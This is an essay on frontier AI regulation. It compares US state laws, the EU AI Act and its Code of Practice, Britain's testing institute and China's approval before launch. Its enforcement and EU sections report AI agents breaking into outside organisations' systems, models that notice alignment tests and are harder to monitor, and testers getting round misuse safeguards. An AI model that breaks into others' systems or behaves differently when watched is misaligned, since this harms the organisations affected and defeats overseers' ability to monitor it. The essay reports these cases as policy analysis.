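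Finding a safety technique or a defence is closer to a best-shot problem, because a good method has to be invented only once. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a joint safety project, which could speed up this work if it had access to models and ran efficiently. But a technique protects people only if developers use it. Even after one country had developed polio vaccines, eradication still depended on every country, and the campaign was unfinished when Barrett wrote decades later.

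Preparing for misuse has mostly local effects. A city that trains its staff to recognise cloned voices protects mainly its own residents, and its neighbour can safely try something else. Governments also have more reason to prepare for misuse than to prevent it. Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing bioterrorism, because most of the benefit goes to others, and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. When the harm is contagious, however, one jurisdiction's mistakes can affect others. Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, which gave other countries no chance to prepare, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. International rules then required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

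In training and release, only governments that host capable developers can let the failure happen, although the weakest-link label can suggest that any government could. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gave eight examples of frontier models in March 2025, five from American companies and three from Chinese ones. If only two jurisdictions can cause the failure, a 10 percent chance in each gives 19 percent overall, compared with 41 percent for five. A country with no such developers can do little about this risk by regulating training, but it can still matter in other ways, such as by renting computers to someone running a stolen copy.

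The number of hosts can grow quickly. Open models trail closed ones by only months in hacking ability, so a country whose developers are half a year behind may soon be able to cause the same failure. With ten hosts, the chance of such a failure would be 65 percent. But defenders may have dealt with a particular danger by the time the tenth country reaches it. A legal threshold based on computing power doesn't track either change well, since a later developer may reach the same ability with less computing. California's advisers therefore recommended that lawmakers be ready to change what the threshold measures as well as its value.

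Calling AI a weakest-link problem also makes cooperation look easier than it is. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to follow, because it could then stop vaccinating. But a country whose rivals have all slowed their AI developers may have a strong reason to speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe, using the same 18-month scenario as Gan's work on risk ceilings. A rule binding all three would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. On average, competition for the prize explains about two-thirds of that gap, and the rest comes from each company counting only its own share of the harm. These figures depend on the scenario's high starting risk, but the incentive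 to race remains at lower ones.

### When one state's rule applies everywhere

Strict rules have effects across borders too. S&P Global quotes a letter complaining that New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, makes the state a "de facto national regulator". In The Regulatory Review, Frazier makes the same objection in constitutional terms, arguing that a state's role as a laboratory doesn't entitle it to experiment on people outside it, who had no vote in choosing its legislators. When the RAISE Act's sponsor promised to keep the whole country and the world safe, Frazier saw a "savior complex" and a tacit admission that the state was regulating beyond its borders.

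Frazier's remedy, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, is for Congress to govern how companies develop frontier models and for states to govern how people use them. The division is sensible if Congress acts, but if it doesn't, people outside a state have no vote on its lax rules either.

The legal question mostly concerns the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court considered California's conditions for selling pork. California imports almost all its pork, so producers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The Court still rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically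 invalid if it controls business outside the state, noting that nearly all state laws have some effect outside the state that passed them.

The decision left some room for Frazier's argument. Judges may still strike down a law whose burden on trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, and only three of the nine justices thought courts could not weigh the two in the pork case. An industry memo, American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), also cites a footnote in which the Court said other parts of the Constitution might limit a state's reach.

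Some critics want a new doctrine. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes that courts strike down state laws that obstruct interstate commerce, but not those that merely burden it. It bases the distinction on *Buck v. Kuykendall*, a 1925 opinion in which Brandeis ruled against Washington State for refusing to let a man run a bus line to Oregon because the route already had enough service. Seven years later, Brandeis defended Oklahoma's power to turn away new ice companies for much the same reason, but the ice business was local and did not cross a state border as the bus line did.

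The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* sides with the states. In the early days of the internet, a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult content because publishers couldn't tell New Yorkers from other users. Companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state, so the essay predicts that challenges to state laws will succeed only with concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible or excessively burdensome.

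This answer works well for rules about what a chatbot may do for a state's residents, but not for rules about training, which change the model for everyone. The states have mostly avoided that problem so far. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company can generally meet these requirements without retraining a model.

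Courts have had few chances to settle the question. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, partly on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that when Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI discrimination law in April 2026, it included a dormant Commerce Clause claim. The department joined the case but argued instead that the law violated equal protection, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues. In July, xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, relying only on the First Amendment. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a judge declined to block the law, mainly because the company had waited too long, and that xAI appealed.

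### Are these spillovers a bad thing?

Gerken and Dawson argue in *Living Under Someone Else's Law* that spillovers are routine in a closely connected union and often useful. Texas's choice of textbooks affects what other states' schools can buy, and California's emissions rules affect the cars Detroit builds. People who dislike a neighbour's rule tend to demand that Congress step in, which forces national politicians to face questions they would rather avoid. After California banned the sale of eggs from hens in cramped cages, Missouri complained that its producers had to spend millions on new cages or lose the Californian market. By 2012 Congress was considering a bill to apply California's standard nationwide. It didn't pass, but large farm businesses had agreed to support some restrictions.

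Something similar may be happening with frontier AI. The House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The state laws it would bar are those "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It is hard to know how much the state laws influenced the draft, but it combines a duty much like theirs with the division of authority that Frazier wants.

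Gerken and Dawson mainly defend the spread of rules. They accept that one state's lax regulation can harm people in neighbouring states, as when pollution drifts downwind. Their argument is therefore much stronger for a strict AI law, which Congress can override, than for a lax one, whose effects may be permanent.

### Would developers move?

A common objection to strict rules is that AI development will move somewhere laxer. Economists describe a related effect, trade leakage, in which some countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise, and polluting production grows elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, discouraged this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out and later by paying developing countries' extra costs. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, points out that the banned chemicals also had fairly cheap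 substitutes. An AI developer told to slow down has no comparable substitute.

There is no well-known case of a frontier developer moving its research to escape an AI safety law. That is weak evidence against the relocation argument, because the laws are new and publishing a safety framework costs far less than moving a laboratory. Moving to another state would achieve little, since state AI laws generally apply to companies that serve the state's residents, wherever those companies are based. xAI responded to laws in Colorado and Minnesota by going to court. The relocation argument therefore rests mainly on the analogy with polluting industries, and it would be more persuasive against a strict limit on training than against the laws that states have passed.

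If a developer did move, the rule might do more harm than good. Suppose one of the five jurisdictions adopts a rule that would cut its developer's risk from 10 to 5 percent. If the developer leaves for a place where its risk is 15 percent, the chance of harm to everyone rises from 41 to 44 percent instead of falling to 38. On these numbers, the rule reduces risk on average if the developer is less than 50 percent likely to leave. If the destination is only as lax as the developer's home was before the rule, moving cancels the benefit but adds no risk.

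Rivals may also respond even if no one relocates. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace alone, the other two also slow down, though not as much. Its restraint therefore has some effect, but much less than a rule binding all three would. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how the prize works, and under different ones rivals might not slow down at all.

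## What have US states tried in regulating frontier AI?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Had it become law, it would have been a test of how developers respond to a strict rule. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

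The shutdown requirement, often called a kill switch, was among the bill's most controversial parts, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The final text applied it only to training and to copies the developer controlled, so it would not have covered weights that someone had downloaded or stolen. It would mainly have helped with hosted models, which developers can usually switch off anyway. The limit on release mattered more for irreversible failures, because it applied while the developer still had the only copy.

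Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of advisers, whose report became the basis for SB 53, also by Wiener. A California Legislature analysis described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

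SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised and dropped the limit on release. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

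These duties can still affect a release. If a developer's framework promises to hold back models above some level of danger, releasing one breaks the law. But the developer chooses that level and can change it if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer.

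AEI argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep today's test methods out of a statute, but a weaker one for leaving out a general limit on dangerous releases, which a legislature could have adopted without specifying the tests.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators had removed a requirement for outside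 audits from an earlier draft after fierce opposition.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Those changes, in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The new article dropped the limit on deployment and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

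The amendment also replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The first version would have applied in full to a start-up that spends $300 million training a model and has almost no customers yet. Under the current laws of all three states, the start-up doesn't have to publish a safety framework. It must report serious incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

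Unlike California, New York will have its law administered by a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will fund the office and must file a statement of who owns them or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can write regulations, including new reporting duties, without new legislation, whereas California's emergency office can only recognise federal reporting rules as a substitute for its own.

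Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to Capitol News Illinois, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state as the third to use "the same core regulatory template". Illinois is the first of the three to require an independent audit.

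The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from 2028, to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and disclosure. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

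The auditor checks compliance rather than safety, so a developer that perfectly followed a weak framework could get a good report. State officials are also entitled only to the redacted version of the report. Even so, an audit could expose a developer that promises a test and then skips it, which outsiders would have trouble discovering from the published framework.

Proposed audit requirements had not become law in the other two states. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Michigan's HB 4668 would require audits but was not close to passing in mid-2026. Massachusetts's S 2630, also pending then, would only require developers to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators.

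The table compares the three enacted laws as they now stand.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research exempt | Same thresholds as California |
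| Definition of catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish, follow and review it yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
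| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | None in this law | Similar to California |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing an ownership statement | Same as New York |
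| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues |
| Rulemaking power | Only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules | General, including new reporting duties | No general power |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Ownership statements from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

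### Which differences count as experiments

The three states agree on which models to cover, what counts as a catastrophe and what a safety framework must discuss. None is testing a different computing threshold or a limit on release, so their results won't help anyone choose between those options.

California and Illinois have also stopped their cities from experimenting. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois allows only the state to regulate frontier models. The usual objection to state laws is that rules on training affect people elsewhere, and this applies to city laws too.

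Audits are the clearest new element. They could show whether qualified auditors exist, what they charge, and whether they find anything developers hadn't already disclosed. Other states can read the published reports for free, which gives them a reason to wait before adopting audits of their own. A developer can satisfy Illinois's law by following a federal one instead, but only if the federal law requires equivalent audits.

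The same companies operate in all three states, so comparing the states' audits or reporting deadlines won't clearly show how each rule affects developers' behavior. Once New York's 72-hour rule takes effect, a developer active there will need to gather the facts within three days, even though California allows more time. New York's reporting period can also start earlier, when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, while California's starts when the developer discovers it. The difference could still matter for regulators. If New York gets a report 12 days before California, its officials may be able to warn other companies, or they may find that the report contains too little to act on.

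The choice of regulator is the best candidate for a real experiment between states, because each agency will make its own decisions about the same companies. California's emergency managers are used to coordinating a response after something has gone wrong, while New York's financial supervisors are used to questioning companies that haven't yet failed. New York's department already requires the firms it supervises to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. However, New York's office also has broader powers and its own funding from developers. If it does better than California's, other states won't know whether to copy the type of agency, the funding or the powers.

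### Enforcement so far

Only California's law, SB 53, is fully in operation. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), it did not cover the first major incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in mid-2026. Wiener called the gap a mistake.

The gap comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which all three states share. A developer must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm reaches the threshold for a catastrophe. It must report that a model deceived it only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent can therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it.

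The same definition covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. This seriously weakens a law meant to give early warning, because a developer can permanently lose control of its weights on the day of the theft and have nothing to report until people are hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a theft of weights, or a model acting on its own, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. The first version of New York's law had a similar rule, but the amendment replaced it with California's.

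A narrow definition does spare regulators many minor reports. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. If OpenAI departed from its framework during the tests, that could be a violation even if the break-in wasn't reportable.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, accusing the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). OpenAI also faces accusations of making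 deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

Public nuisance is an old legal claim that California could bring against many kinds of business without a frontier AI law, so the suit may be better evidence of the reach of general law than of the effect of SB 53. California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. Developers may be complying, officials may not have found the violations, or a fine of $1 million may not be worth a long case.

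Employees could help officials find violations, but SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports what she reasonably believes is a legal violation, but it helps less when the danger breaks no law.

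California's first yearly summaries of incidents and of reports from covered employees are due from 1 January 2027. A review of SB 53's definitions is due by the same date, but it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, not of incidents. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's by the start of 2029. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. That is likely, if only because no other state will have a full year of experience for others to study.

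### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated a different part of AI, systems that help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required developers of these systems, and the companies using them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law produced no results because legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to the end of June, then replaced it in May, before it had applied to anyone and before any court had ruled on xAI's challenge.

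Under the laboratories argument, this was a much better subject for a state experiment than frontier AI. Most of the people affected would have been Coloradans. Employers and lenders make such decisions every day, so researchers could have begun comparing outcomes within a year or two. If the law had proved too strict or too weak, the state could have amended it.

It can be sensible to replace a badly drafted law before companies have spent money complying with it, and two years of preparation may have revealed real problems. But preparation couldn't show whether the law would reduce discrimination or whether the predicted costs were exaggerated. Other states mostly learned what Livermore calls political information: how strongly businesses would resist, and that the federal government would join a lawsuit against the state. A legislature considering a similar law still has to rely on forecasts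 from the law's supporters and the companies opposed to it.

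## What do the EU, British and Chinese designs test?

The American frontier laws differ mostly in their audits, deadlines and regulators, so a government that wants to compare more varied designs has to look abroad. The European Union puts legal duties on the developers of the most advanced models. Britain has no law specific to those models, but government scientists test them. China requires companies to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public.

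### The EU's duties on advanced models

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so officials can hear about a model before its training ends. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most capable, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra rules stop applying only if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

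The duties themselves are short and general. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. For the detail, most companies rely on a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lays out roughly this sequence:

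1. The developer writes a safety framework with measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and the protections that each level requires. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.
2. It assesses four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and mass manipulation) and any others it identifies.
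3. It brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, after allowing a margin for error.
5. It gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day of release.

The Model Report contains much more than American states receive. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, describe its security, and outline how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to deal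 with the risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing.

As in California, the developer decides what counts as acceptable, but here it has to defend that decision to officials who can see the evidence and act if they find it unconvincing. The developer doesn't need their approval to release, however. If it is acting in good faith, it can also deliver its full report up to 15 business days after release, provided it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

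A three-week delay may do little harm for a hosted model but could be too long for open weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after launching the hosted version. A developer that followed the same timetable and used the whole extension could deliver its full report nine days after the weights were public. The Code lists irreversibility among the traits that make a risk systemic, and defines it to include changes that would take extraordinary effort, money or time to repair. However, the Code doesn't require a longer wait or a second opinion just because a step, such as publishing weights, is irreversible.

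The AI Act covers open models. Developers of ordinary open models are exempt from some paperwork, but the exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. The Code also suggests initially withholding the weights to reduce risk. However, its security rules stop applying once the weights are public, and they never apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. These exemptions make sense as far as theft is concerned, since a thief gains little from stealing weights when the same or better ones can be downloaded.

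The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list doesn't include Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act and persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

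### What the AI Office can stop

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

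The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the first tool of choice. If a developer offers during a formal dialogue to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding (European Commission, *Article 93*). In September 2026, however, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described the mention of recall in connection with actual incidents as new.

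A recall, like the kill switch proposed in SB 1047, would help mainly with hosted models, and the developer could still run the model outside Europe.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that officials had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and wanted to know more about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and about an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organisations. By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since.

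The Hugging Face break-in is the best direct comparison so far between two of these designs, because the same event fell under both. California's SB 53 didn't require a report, but OpenAI notified the European authorities under the AI Act, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Code sets a reporting deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The breaches expressly include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out, and they must be reported even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the American state laws require someone to be hurt first.

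The European definition has gaps too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems. The article also points out that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

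It is also unclear how far the Act applies inside a laboratory. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether it covers the summer's incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, if it is essential to a product or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Code also requires its signatories to assess risks throughout development. But a company that kept its best model for its own researchers, with no plan to sell it in Europe, might owe the AI Office very little. SB 53 is weaker in most other ways, but it requires summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use.

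### Delays and staffing

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the law also extended the AI Office's supervision to some systems that developers build on their own models. The Omnibus did not change the main timetable for general-purpose models, so those already on the market before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply.

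The postponement is a loss for anyone hoping to learn from Europe. Like the Colorado law that never took effect, the high-risk rules would have been a quick and fairly safe test. Europe may have good reasons to wait, since many of the technical standards aren't ready, but governments will now probably see frontier rules in operation before they get much evidence from the high-risk rules, which are the easier case.

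The AI Office may not be able to use what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups say that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

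The drafters had also expected the rules to cover only about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the computing threshold within a few years, which would leave a small staff little time for each. The Commission can raise the threshold or accept more arguments from developers whose models are no longer near the frontier.

The EU appears to be adjusting its design. The drafters asked for a confidential whistleblower channel, and the AI Office had opened one by the start of enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts now advises the AI Office.

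Other jurisdictions can learn from the EU whether legal obligations improve developers' risk management. Most companies already publish some kind of safety framework. If the AI Office finds weak reasoning in a Model Report and gets the developer to delay a release or add a safeguard, that will be evidence that the law adds something. If every report passes without a serious question, either the developers could be careful or the office could be unable to tell whether they are. As of early December 2026, the public record consists mostly of requests for information.

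### Britain's testing without a statute

Britain has no law that requires a developer to test a frontier model, write a safety framework or notify the government before release. General laws on hacking, data protection and product safety still apply. The government does have the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025.

A developer that agrees to take part gives the institute access to a model, sometimes before release. The institute's staff then test what the model can do in hacking, biology and chemistry, whether it would evade its supervisors, and how easily someone could get round its safeguards. They give their findings to the developer and publish some of them. The developer decides what to do next. The institute can't force it to give access or stop it from releasing a model that had a bad result.

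The institute can test open models without such an agreement because it can download them. This includes Chinese models whose developers have no obligation to cooperate with British officials. Once a model has been released, though, the tests can only help people prepare, for example by showing which attacks defenders should expect.

The institute's main advantage is its staff. The people who drafted the EU's Safety and Security chapter cited it as a model for the AI Office, even though it "does not even have regulation to enforce". They said it had attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by sending headhunters to California, hiring quickly and paying unusually well for government work.

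Some of the institute's results would be hard to get from a law alone. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. This is a measured improvement, though the testers got round both. A regulator who read only the two companies' frameworks might have found them almost identical.

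More recently, the institute has found a problem with testing itself. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside the test. In November the European Commission, which can compel answers, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Skilled testers can identify questions that a regulator with legal powers can require companies to answer.

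Britain can show the EU and China how much a state can learn by being useful and well informed. The United States is trying this too. CSIS reports that CAISI, the American government's testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. Such cooperation is weak evidence of how an unwilling company would behave, or a willing one that got a bad result two weeks before a launch. The companies also choose which models to offer and how long the testers have. Britain's institute depends on their goodwill and may hesitate to embarrass them, although it has published many unfavourable findings.

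The British government promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024 but has not introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" to that end. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September.

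A reasonable argument for this order is that most frontier models come from the United States and China, and a British rule on its own would not cover how companies train them there. The argument is less convincing for Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and for simple duties such as reporting a theft of weights. Britain could adopt those duties now and amend them later to fit an agreement. Until it does, nobody can compare its testing with and without legal backing.

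### China's approval before launch

China regulates generative AI mainly as a source of public information. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this broadly enough to include general chatbots. In practice a company goes through these steps:

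1. It tests the service against a national technical standard and writes up the results.
2. It applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submits its assessment, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the application and try out the service, then pass it to the national regulator for a decision.
4. If the regulator registers the service, the company can open it to the public.
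5. Within ten working days of starting, the company files details of its algorithm, such as its type and purpose, under separate rules from 2022.

An app built on a model that someone else has registered goes through a shorter local procedure. After launch, a company that finds illegal content must remove it, retrain or adjust the model, and report the matter. Officials can inspect or suspend the service and ask about its training data.

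By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services, an average of about 18 a month since the measures took effect, and the number has kept growing. A large bureaucracy can therefore carry out approval before launch, and the requirement hasn't prevented Chinese companies from producing models that are only months behind the American frontier. They might have moved faster without it, but we can't tell by comparing them with American companies, because American export controls have also limited the chips they can buy.

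The technical standard TC260-003, published in February 2024, sets unusually specific thresholds. Developers must reject a source of training data if a sample shows that more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the service must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a random sample of 1,000. A second bank must hold at least 500 questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300.

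A third question bank tests whether the service refuses too often. It has at least 500 questions that the service should answer, on subjects such as China's history, culture and political system, and the service may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample. A similar test would be a good idea in rules elsewhere, because a developer penalised only for harmful answers can always do better by refusing more. A national standard built on the same approach replaced the document in November 2025.

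The numbers are well suited to controlling content. A service can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for a politically embarrassing remark, which the company can delete, but not for working instructions for a pathogen. The 31 risks also mostly concern content: undermining "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial rules, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The standard also tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it provides no question bank or pass mark for this.

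The tests also measure how a service answers, not what its model could do after someone with access to the weights trained it to stop refusing.

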